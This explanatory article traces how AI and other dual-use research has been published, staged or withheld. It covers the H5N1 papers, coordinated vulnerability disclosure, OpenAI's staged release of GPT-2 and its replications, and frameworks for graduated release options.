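# Graduated and yes-or-no controls on the release of AI research

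## The yes-or-no publication decision and its history before 2019

When developers of artificial intelligence (AI) finish research, they decide how much of it other people may see, copy or use. The simplest approach is a yes-or-no, or binary, decision to publish the work or withhold it. A graduated control falls between these options by varying what the developer releases, when, to whom, or for which uses. The choice matters most for dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Much AI research is dual-use because it produces general abilities, such as writing text or imitating a voice, rather than tools for a single job.

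AI researchers have traditionally leaned towards publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point to the backlash against a closed-access AI journal and to the leading conferences' growing demand for code and data alongside papers. Openness spreads the benefits of research and lets other scientists check and extend the work. Whittlestone and Ovadya also cite the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI of 2018, whose principles include both that AI research should remain open to all and that restricting access is prudent where misuse would endanger public health or safety and is likely to occur.

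Partial release was already common in AI before anybody proposed it as a safety measure. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that labs seldom released a complete working system and often left out the models, data or code needed to repeat the work easily. The labs' reasons were mostly practical or commercial.

### What "publish?" asks

In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) take as their example voice cloning, in which software learns a person's voice from recordings and then speaks in it. Voice cloning is useful for translation and audio editing, but also for scams, political propaganda and market manipulation.

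Suppose a team has built such a system. Its research output, meaning anything the project could release, includes a paper describing the method, the source code, the training data (here, many hours of recorded speech), and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The output may also include a running system, such as a website where a visitor uploads a clip and types a sentence. Finally, it includes the bare finding, for instance that one minute of speech is enough to fool a relative on the telephone. The team can release any of these without the others.

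A team deciding whether to publish a voice-cloning model also has to decide which parts to release, when, to whom, and for what use. It might publish the method and keep the weights. In the United States in 2019, a caller could easily fake the number that showed on the other person's screen, so the team might wait until telephone companies had made that harder. It might share the weights only with other speech researchers, who have a use for them that the general public mostly lacks. It might also restrict how people use the model. Lyrebird, a company that sold voice cloning, made its users speak particular phrases instead of accepting any recording, which made it harder to clone someone without consent.

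Whether the team can reverse a release depends on which part it has released. It cannot recall a paper, a code file or a set of weights once strangers have copied it. It can shut down a website or block a user, because the model stays on the team's own servers, but the audio clips that people have already made stay in circulation, and people still know that the technology works. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this pattern an "access ratchet", since wider access to a technology can seldom be undone. The order of steps therefore matters, because a team can open a website first and publish the weights later, but it cannot confine people to the website once it has published the weights.

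### Three hazards

Ovadya and Whittlestone also separate three ways in which research can help someone do harm, and each needs its own control.

A product hazard is software that people can misuse as it is, such as a free voice-cloning program. Such software helps people who have little skill or are not motivated enough to put in much effort. The developer can reduce the hazard by making the product check for consent, limit who can log in, or mark its output as synthetic.

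A data hazard comes from detailed information such as blueprints, code, training data and model weights. This information helps people who have some technical ability but no research staff. Restrictions on the website do not stop them if the weights are on a public server, so the developer has to withhold the files or choose who gets them.

An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an idea. For example, a criminal who has never considered cloning a voice may read about it in the newspaper. Withholding files does not prevent this, because a headline is enough to convey the idea. The relevant control is restraint in what researchers tell journalists.

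These controls can work against each other. Telephone companies may not spend money on stopping faked numbers until the public is worried about voice scams, but that worry increases the attention hazard. Ovadya and Whittlestone reasonably leave this conflict unresolved, since the answer depends on whether defenders or criminals are slower to catch on.

Their evidence that withholding some parts makes a difference is weaker. They cite Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video. Its developers described it but did not share the code, and after three years nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. That fits the claim that misuse is much less likely without such a product, but it is one case, and a shortage of engineers or interest could explain the lack of a product equally well.

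### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists faced the question earlier with two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a briefing for the US Congress. Nobody knew whether the virus could spread readily among mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups that tried to find out, one under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. The groups used different methods, but each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Health officials could use the results to watch for similar changes in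 wild viruses, but someone could also use the methods to start a pandemic.

The government sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside scientists, lawyers and security specialists set up after the anthrax letters of 2001. The board's recommendations are not binding, and it had never advised restricting a paper. In 2005 it had recommended full publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a May 2012 article from *Nature*, gives an inside account of what followed. The manuscripts began to arrive by courier on 12 October 2011, with orders to destroy them after review. The members argued for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of e-mails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, and on 21 November they recommended redaction.

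The official statements are in an appendix to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In the first, dated 20 December 2011, the NIH announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out "the methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments". In *Science* the following month, the board members said their recommendation was unanimous and called it unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought the world should know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but that only a limited group should learn how. It was already too late to contain the attention hazard, because Fouchier had described his results at a meeting in Malta in September 2011.

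The advice was thus a graduated control, with a cut version for the public and the full version for people who needed it. But no system yet existed for giving those people the full version. The NIH said in its statement that the government was "working to establish a mechanism" for secure access, and the editors of both journals would not commit to the cuts until they had seen it. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, from January 2012, quotes Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, as saying that designing such a system was "not our job".

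John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario with colleagues about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a way to give such results to a limited set of vetted users. He said they told the board, to no effect. In 2007 the board had also recommended that the government develop strategies for communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication. Little came of the recommendation because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures.

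#### Why nobody could build the sharing system in time

American law mostly treated research as either unrestricted or restricted, with little in between. A 1985 presidential directive leaves fundamental research unrestricted and makes classification the proper tool when the government must restrict it. Export-control law, which requires a licence before certain technical information goes to foreigners, also exempts fundamental research. In GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explains that this exemption applies only while researchers share their results freely and openly, so they lose it if they agree to limit access for any reason.

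Perversely, publishing the methods to the whole world needed no American export licence, while sending them to a short list of vetted flu scientists could need one. The rules also apply within the United States. Gottron and Shea describe the "deemed export", in which telling a foreign student in an American laboratory counts as sending the information abroad. Both research groups became subject to export controls when they reluctantly accepted the board's first recommendation. When the board met again in March 2012, officials had to obtain licences from the American and Dutch governments before the foreign experts could read the new drafts. The experts read them on paper and returned the copies.

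Besides the legal obstacle, Gottron and Shea list other questions a restricted system would have had to settle: who would store and control the information, how to judge applicants now and in future, what penalty would deter readers from passing on the details, and how to share the information across borders without breaking treaties. They thought enough federal money might overcome these problems, and noted that the government already vetted researchers who wanted to handle dangerous pathogens. It had no similar process for deciding who could read about the virus.

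The WHO convened 22 people in Geneva on 16 and 17 February to look for a practical solution, but they found none that anyone could set up quickly. Some also doubted that redaction would work, since the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could probably fill the gaps. Their report, which the National Academies reprint, records a consensus that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given the urgency of the public health need. Most of those attending were academic flu researchers, who had their own reasons to favour publication, but their diplomatic worry was hard to dismiss. Under a 2011 agreement, countries that supply flu samples share in the benefits of research on them, and a country that could not read the results might stop sending samples.

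#### The reversal

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and considered revised manuscripts, new unpublished data on the virus in the wild, and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

According to the board's written findings, the majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters judged the Fouchier manuscript "immediately and directly enabling". The majority still advised leaving out of the paper any further information that would allow someone to build a virus with both properties.

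The written findings do not give the missing sharing system as a reason for the change, though members raised it with reporters. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had said legal and security obstacles ruled out a system "for only some people and not others". Scientific American reported that Francis Collins, the NIH director, told the board that foreign freedom-of-information laws and export rules made a quick system impossible. The NSABB's later *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) gives a milder account, in which officials told the board that they had not yet identified a mechanism but were still exploring one.

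All these accounts agree that no such system was available on the day of the vote. It is harder to tell whether its absence decided the result. The new information gave the majority a separate reason to change its mind, and six members voted against publication even though the only alternative was to withhold. But Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access, so at least some of those who voted for publication were choosing their second preference.

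Collins announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed an export licence even to submit his manuscript to an American journal. He threatened to go ahead without one. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He eventually applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* published the paper on 22 June.

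In 2013, a Dutch court upheld the licence requirement for publishing the H5N1 findings, as CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court annulled that judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds, as Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) recounts. This left open whether a government may require a licence to publish basic science.

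By November 2012 the board was describing the problem in general terms, writing in its draft report that decisions about distributing research information "are binary", with the information either communicated openly or severely restricted, for example by classification. It urged governments to discuss options in between. *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting a paper to selected readers in future, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system for readers with a need to know.

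The US government focused on catching such work earlier. A policy of 29 March 2012 required funding agencies to review their projects on fifteen listed pathogens and toxins for dual-use danger. The NIH reviewed 785 projects and flagged ten, seven of them on influenza. Early review has an advantage because researchers can still redesign an experiment they haven't run. For existing results, however, the policy's strongest measures were to request voluntary redaction, classify the research, or stop funding it. In a footnote, the government warned that restricting publication might trigger export controls.

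### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

For decades, computer security has had a working option between publishing and withholding. Software vulnerabilities are flaws that let an attacker do something the owner never meant to allow. Information about them is dual-use, because a description that helps the maker repair a flaw also helps a criminal exploit it. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed delay.

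*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest description. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such cases since 1988. The guide reduces the process to two questions that everyone who knows of the flaw keeps asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

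A typical case has six phases:

1. A finder discovers the flaw.
2. The finder, or someone acting for the finder, reports it to the vendor, the company or group that makes the product.
3. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against other work.
4. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch.
5. The vendor or the finder tells the public about the flaw and the remedy.
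6. The people who run the software install the patch.

CERT/CC lists nearly the same phases in its current online guide, which adapts an international standard. Vendors commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours. Publication normally follows after 45 to 90 days, though Householder and colleagues advise both sides to treat this as a starting point for negotiation rather than a hard deadline. Everyone has reason to move faster if attackers are already using the flaw.

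The deadline is partly a concession to people who distrust secrecy. Some finders prefer full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once, sometimes with working attack code, without notifying the vendor. They argue that this lets users defend themselves, other researchers confirm the result, and customers press the vendor to act. At the other extreme, some vendors would rather nobody ever heard of the flaw. According to the guide, it is nearly impossible to measure how well permanent silence works, because the cases stay hidden. A fixed delay gives the vendor time and assures the finder that this time is limited.

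The arrangement works best when a patch exists. Attackers can use a description of the flaw against every user before the patch, but once users have installed it, the description does little harm and shows other programmers which mistake to avoid. The few people given early access are the ones who can fix the flaw, so there is seldom much argument about who should be included.

Publishing a vulnerability on an agreed date works less well where patching is slow, because it still exposes people whose devices have not been patched. A hospital may update a doctor's desktop computer long before it updates a scanner, and a networked device on a remote pipeline may need a visit from a technician. On Android phones, a patch could have to pass from the developer of a software component to Google, then to the manufacturer, then to the network operator, and could fail at any step.

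A secret is also harder to keep when more parties know it. If each of *n* parties independently has a probability *p* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 2 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent for five parties and 64 per cent for fifty. Even if nobody leaks a flaw, someone else may find it. Two separate parties found Heartbleed, a software flaw from 2014. CPO Magazine reports that organisations are considering major changes to how they report and repair flaws because they expect attackers with AI tools to discover them at "machine speed". That would shorten the time for which disclosure can safely be delayed.

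A coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC, does much of the daily work of keeping a group together. If fifty participants all dealt with one another, they would have 1,225 relationships to manage, but with a coordinator in the middle they have fifty. The coordinator finds the right person at each company, settles disputes, keeps track of who knows what, and tries to get everyone ready for the same date, though it can become a bottleneck in a busy case. The sanction for publishing early is informal. A vendor that does so to protect its own customers, leaving other vendors' customers exposed, may not be told about the next flaw. Householder and colleagues compare this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who would cheat each other in a single game have reason to cooperate if they expect to play again.

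Together with Gottron and Shea's list, this helps explain why security researchers had a middle option and virologists did not. In computer security, a coordinator can hold the information and share it with people who can write a patch, and anyone who breaches the terms can be excluded from future cases. For the flu papers, somebody would have had to invent each part of this system in a few weeks, for readers in dozens of countries and under export law that made it harder. Whittlestone and Ovadya write that biotechnology and computer security both have established procedures and institutions behind such decisions. Biology does have them for handling microbes, but it did not have them for handling papers when the flu papers raised the question in 2011.

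The flu papers also had no equivalent of a patch, so an institution alone would not have been enough. The NSABB came close to the security researchers' reasoning in its November draft, when it suggested delaying publication of a finding until countermeasures were tested and widely available. But a vaccine takes far longer than 90 days to develop and distribute, and no single vendor is responsible for making people immune.

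Voice cloning falls between the two cases. Telephone companies can make faked numbers harder to use, and banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, so a delay could help if those firms knew what was coming and acted on it. No patch would fully solve the problem, though, and in 2019 no coordinator existed to notify the firms. AI researchers who wanted to share a model only with trustworthy people had to check the applicants themselves, often by what Ovadya and Whittlestone call "error-prone ad-hoc Googling".

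## GPT-2 and the first staged release of a language model, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco research company that had begun as a non-profit, announced a language model called GPT-2. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and it can write by doing this repeatedly. GPT-2 was trained on eight million web pages and could keep to a subject for a page or more. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news report featuring Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. About half its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in its training data, such as Brexit, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

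OpenAI published a paper, the code for generating text, and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or fill social media with abuse and spam. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected other groups to reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. The press later described the decision more bluntly, as in The Next Web's headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

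Toby Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews to reconstruct how OpenAI decided on a staged release. Staff experimented with early versions of the model in 2018, and some colleagues urged them not to release anything before the American midterm elections that November. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered generating fake news about Theresa May that winter and being startled by how good it was. OpenAI feared misuse, but Cameron also wanted to change publication habits while the stakes were still low, so that the field would be ready when they rose. OpenAI also wanted to frame the subject before somebody else did, because in January Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model.

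### Size as a stand-in for danger

The February announcement gave no timetable for releasing the rest of the model. OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, when it set out a plan to release a family of models one at a time, weakest first, and to study the effects after each step. MIT Technology Review described the plan as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

GPT-2 came in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. (OpenAI's early posts give the first three as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Nobody could measure directly how dangerous each version was, so OpenAI judged the risk largely by size. Larger versions wrote more coherently and needed less human help. For example, someone who wanted a hundred fake product reviews would have to throw away more failures from the smallest model than from the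 largest. Because a release of weights is irreversible, it made sense to start with the least capable version.

Because a model's size tracks its general ability, the small model was worse not only at propaganda but at anything a novelist or a programmer might want from it. Shevlane adds that a lab staging a release faces the difficulty of picking out what is both new and risky in its model. OpenAI concentrated on text generation, where rival models were clearly weaker. Language models can also help a government sort through private messages, but Google's BERT, released the year before, could already do that sort of work about as well, so withholding GPT-2 on those grounds would have achieved little.

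### From February to November

For the first three months, the public had only the 124-million-parameter version, about 8 per cent of the full size. In May, OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version. It said many others could already train a similar model, and that it had also considered demand for beneficial uses, evidence of actual use, and how much work people still had to do to get good text.

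OpenAI also published about 250,000 samples of text per generation setting from each model, including the two it was still holding back. This was also a graduated control, because researchers could study the large model's writing and train software to recognise it without having the weights.

The 774-million-parameter version followed in August, together with OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. By then four research groups had access to the unreleased full model. A team at Cornell University studied whether readers believed its output. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect its text after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of writing). OpenAI drew up a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing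 models and published it so that other labs could reuse it. American biosecurity advisers had wanted a similar arrangement for the bird-flu papers in 2011, but OpenAI needed it for only four institutions, all American, and held the files itself.

OpenAI's staff meanwhile monitored online forums for signs of misuse. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

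In August OpenAI planned to release the full 1.5-billion-parameter model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it a reason not to. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model in November along with a detector for its text. *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledges that other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI went ahead with its last stage to give other developers a complete example of the process.

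### What the partners measured

The best-known study from the interval is *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, the Cornell partners, and Miles Brundage, who worked on the release at OpenAI. Because of Brundage's role, it was not a fully independent evaluation. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a *New York Times* story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and let the model write the rest. Then they threw out the worst results, as a propagandist would. For each model size, they recruited about 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated it on a four-step scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible".

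Readers found selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for the two larger models. In one group, 72 per cent of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for the genuine article. OpenAI also reported average credibility scores of 6.07 out of ten for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. It cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The larger increase was between the 355-million model and the 774-million model, which OpenAI had already released in August.

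These comparisons rest on very few texts. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* lists three machine-written stories for the 355-million-parameter model and describes four for each of the others, all about the same ship. The smallest model in the study always got a two-sentence opening, while the later rounds also used one-sentence openings. Some of the nine-point gap could therefore come from the choice of stories. The researchers also seem to have screened the stories less strictly than their description suggests. Their example of a mistake they screened out is a line explaining DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, but that line appears in one of the stories they list as shown to readers. In another, an ambassador talks about "legitimate game-show celebrations".

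Two-thirds of readers still called such stories credible, which may have more to do with how people read online than with the model. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* reports that readers could spot errors of grammar and fact and still conclude that a story was authentic. Although most readers found the stories credible, reading them did little to change anyone's views on policy.

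The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any had done so, or that one would gain much over writing its own propaganda.

Detection was the closest equivalent to a software patch, because releasing the generator would be less risky if websites could reliably recognise machine-written text. Simple detectors became less accurate as the GPT-2 models grew, from 88 per cent on the smallest model's text to 74 per cent on the largest's. A detector that OpenAI built by retraining another language model was about 95 per cent accurate on the largest model's text.

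OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that judges 95 per cent of each kind correctly will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. At 99.9 per cent, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. The 2019 detector was therefore useful as one clue among several, and OpenAI recommended combining it with human judgment and information about where a text came from. Publishing the detector also allowed anyone trying to evade it to practise against it.

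### Copies by other groups

How long the staged release could delay access to GPT-2 depended on how soon people outside OpenAI could replicate it. The paper described the method and the training text came from the public web, so the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, which Shevlane puts at $25,000 to $50,000. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

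One replicator was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany. He announced in June that he had reproduced the largest model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and that its air of mystery had made the project more attractive: "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" This is an example of the attention hazard, since he might not have bothered without that mystery.

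Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called Leahy and described possible misuses in more detail, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy was impressed but still inclined to publish. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then told him that he didn't think GPT-2 itself would do much harm, but that it was important for researchers to feel free to hold back when something more dangerous came along. Leahy changed his mind at once and withheld his model, which later proved much weaker than he had thought.

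On 22 August, while OpenAI's full model was still unreleased, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy online. Its test scores generally fell between those of OpenAI's two largest versions. The students had emailed the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice but received no reply, and they never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy staff. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose the style of its text, such as that of an online conspiracy-theory forum.

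Google supported several of these projects. Its cloud-computing division gave Leahy computing time worth roughly 43,000 dollars by his estimate, and gave the Brown students about 500,000 dollars' worth, most of which Gokaslan said they wasted. He thought a patient person could have done the same work for under 10,000 dollars. He said Google wanted researchers to see how easily they could train large models on its chips. Google asked the students to release their model quietly. The chip maker NVIDIA had a similar interest, and in August it published code for training an even larger model but did not release that model's weights.

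Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because a malicious user had to wait about four to seven months to download something like the full GPT-2. OpenAI came to accept that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy, and Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release.

Several companies did cooperate. Hugging Face, though publicly committed to open-source AI, agreed not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, also held back, though it thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger. Facebook, Google and Microsoft each withheld some language models over the following year. Shevlane thinks companies found this easier than universities because they can review papers before publication and have policy staff who talk to their counterparts elsewhere. At one large AI conference in 2020, by contrast, the papers came from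 nearly 500 organisations, and more than half of the papers had only academic authors. The big companies followed OpenAI's caution more than its method, mostly returning to a yes-or-no control by withholding the weights with no schedule for staged release.

#### GROVER

In May, Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, introduced GROVER. The model resembled GPT-2, but they had trained it on news articles specifically to write fake ones. A user gave it a headline and a web address, and it produced an article to match. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. Two models of equal size could thus differ a good deal in how useful they were to a propagandist, which is a problem for a release policy based on size.

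Zellers's team published the training code, the smaller generators, and detectors of every size. It held back the largest generator but gave it to researchers who asked by email. Lawfare, a law and security publication, attributes the team's restraint partly to OpenAI's argument. Zellers told Shevlane that he wasn't worried about the model, because the detector was a good enough defence. He said he waited mainly to avoid annoying colleagues who were worried. He most feared that researchers without access to large models would be unable to respond when an adversary built one.

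Defenders thus had much wider access to GROVER than to GPT-2, but the security was weak. Zellers vetted applicants by searching for their names online, and thought a real name and a university address helped. An attacker might also have been able to recover the generator from the public detector, since the detector was adapted from it. The team released everything in September, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, reasoning that comparable models were already public.

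### Hype, exclusion and the missing harm

Many researchers saw the February announcement as publicity. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test of word prediction by 0.8 points, and added, "So it's dangerous now." Another wrote that the work was mainstream and asked what withholding it could achieve. They were right that the methods were familiar, but the quality of GPT-2's writing was new, and a small gain on a test can accompany a large change in what people can do with a model.

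Shevlane has a good explanation for why the accusation of hype was so hard to dispel. A powerful new ability is a source of both risk and scientific credit, so OpenAI could hardly have warned about its own model without also seeming to boast of a breakthrough. University researchers already resented how much credit went to the big laboratories.

Academics also objected that they could not study the model. OpenAI's samples and later partnerships answered this only in part. Samples of a model's text are a poor substitute for experimenting on the model, and the partnerships came months after the announcement. They covered four institutions, which left out almost everyone, including many people who knew how to test such systems. When wider access for researchers conflicted with keeping the weights from spreading, OpenAI generally chose to stop the spread. The researchers at fast.ai, a group that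 teaches machine learning, were less hostile than some. They agreed that judging malicious use takes people from several fields, and *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) makes a case for release but leaves open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

The third complaint was that nobody had shown any harm. AI21 Labs thought the risk of fake news was small compared with the benefits of easier writing, and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparisons with older tools such as Photoshop were flawed, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

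OpenAI's better defence was that researchers needed practice, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. Cameron told Shevlane that if they didn't start changing their habits "when it will seem like a big joke", they wouldn't be ready when it mattered. The same argument had persuaded Leahy. CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community* credits the decision with starting the debate. But practising on a harmless model can amount to a false alarm, which may make people take the next warning less seriously. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, looking back on the decision that year. He made a comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By then, Willison notes, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about 20 dollars.

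### How far the quiet results can be trusted

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One would expect this result if GPT-2 was harmless, but also if the staged release had worked, or if people were misusing the model where OpenAI couldn't see them.

Nobody released the full GPT-2 in February, so there was no direct comparison case. The closest is the Brown copy, which had been public for more than two months by the time OpenAI reported, and no strong evidence of misuse had turned up by then. This counts somewhat against the idea that withholding the weights had kept people safe, though two months is a short time for someone to build a disinformation campaign and for others to notice it.

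Skilled misuse would have been hard to find. A government's propaganda office has no reason to discuss its plans on forums, as amateurs do, and a detector with 95 per cent accuracy could not have picked out its generated articles from the rest of the web. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

The episode also did not test whether OpenAI would have stopped the release. Its posts in May and August listed the factors it was weighing and said that bad news might change the plan, but did not specify how much misuse would be enough to change it. By the last stage, stopping would have protected very little because comparable models were already public.

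## The options between publishing and withholding: the debate of 2019 to 2021

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by its own judgement, and other developers had no agreed way of deciding when to do the same. In 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the larger versions, Ovadya and Whittlestone set out the options between publishing and withholding. They thought that a choice between "open" and "closed" tended to polarise researchers, and that with more options to discuss, people who disagreed about openness in general might still agree on how to handle a particular project.

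### The menu of release options

Ovadya and Whittlestone sort the options by what a team releases, when, and to whom. They list seven kinds of content: a system that people can run, one that they can modify, source code, training data, trained models, the paper or concept, and ideas for harmful uses. Most of these come in degrees. For example, a team can describe its method in outline or in full, and can release a stronger or weaker model.

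They give five timings:

- Immediate release.
- Timed release, in which the team fixes a date that leaves others time to prepare, as security researchers do.
- Periodic evaluation, in which the team holds the work back and reassesses the risk at set intervals, such as every two months.
- Evented release, in which the team waits for something to happen elsewhere, such as another group publishing the same technique.
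- Staged release, in which the team releases increasingly powerful systems, either on a timetable or in response to events.

A research team can distribute material in four ways. It can give access to everyone, or it can require applications and judge each one. It can use safety levels, under which a person or organisation that passes an audit may see all material at that level without applying again for each project. Finally, research groups that already trust one another can form an access community with a shared store of files.

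Seven kinds of content, five timings and four forms of distribution make 140 nominal combinations. The voice-cloning team, for example, could choose harmful-use ideas, immediate release and an access community. It would then immediately tell fraud specialists at banks and telephone companies about the scams it foresees, without telling newspapers. This would start the defensive work while limiting the attention hazard, provided that such a community exists.

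The team could also combine evented release with access on request, giving the trained model's weights to speech researchers who apply, but only after a chosen event. If the team waits until another lab publishes a similar model, its own release adds little to the danger, but researchers building detectors get the model no sooner than criminals get the other lab's. If it waits until banks stop accepting voice as proof of identity, the delay protects more people but could last for years.

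Other combinations make little sense. For example, a staged public release of harmful-use ideas would fail if even the vaguest version gave a criminal enough information. The team also has to choose a combination for each output, and the choice for one output can undo the choice for another.

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, later added a fourth heading for permitted uses. A licence or contract might forbid passing a model on, or limit its use to a stated purpose. The Partnership also pointed out finer choices, such as releasing code that trains a model on one graphics processor, which is less useful to a malicious group than code that runs easily on hundreds.

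Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote that, besides a list of options, the field would need guidelines for matching options to cases, a process for applying them, someone to decide who gets access, training for researchers, and organisations to run all this. They worked out only the options in detail, which was probably the easiest part.

### Four obstacles

Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe four problems that any attempt to limit access will meet.

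The composition problem is that two pieces of research that each look harmless can be dangerous together. One team might publish a way to copy a voice from a short clip, and another a program that holds a natural conversation. Somebody could combine them into a system that automates phone scams, yet a reviewer who saw only one of the projects might have had no reason to object. The problem may be especially hard in machine learning because developers can often adapt a model trained for one task to another.

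The slow drip problem is that research often advances in small steps, with no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, its developer can always argue that the increase in risk is too small to justify withholding it.

The conflation problem is that a field's legitimate goal may also be what an attacker wants. A program that converses convincingly can comfort lonely people or manipulate voters, so developers cannot remove the harmful ability and keep the useful one. This limits what a team can achieve by varying the content of a release, and the team may have to rely on choosing the users or the timing instead.

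The defector problem arises when most groups agree to hold back and one does not. The defector may then gain a competitive advantage. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a company that delays a product to work on safeguards, while a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar product without them.

Withholding research completely has these problems too, so they do not by themselves favour a yes-or-no decision. Ovadya and Whittlestone reply that a control can reduce harm without stopping misuse for ever, if it slows the spread of a harmful technology and people use the time to build defences.

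### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

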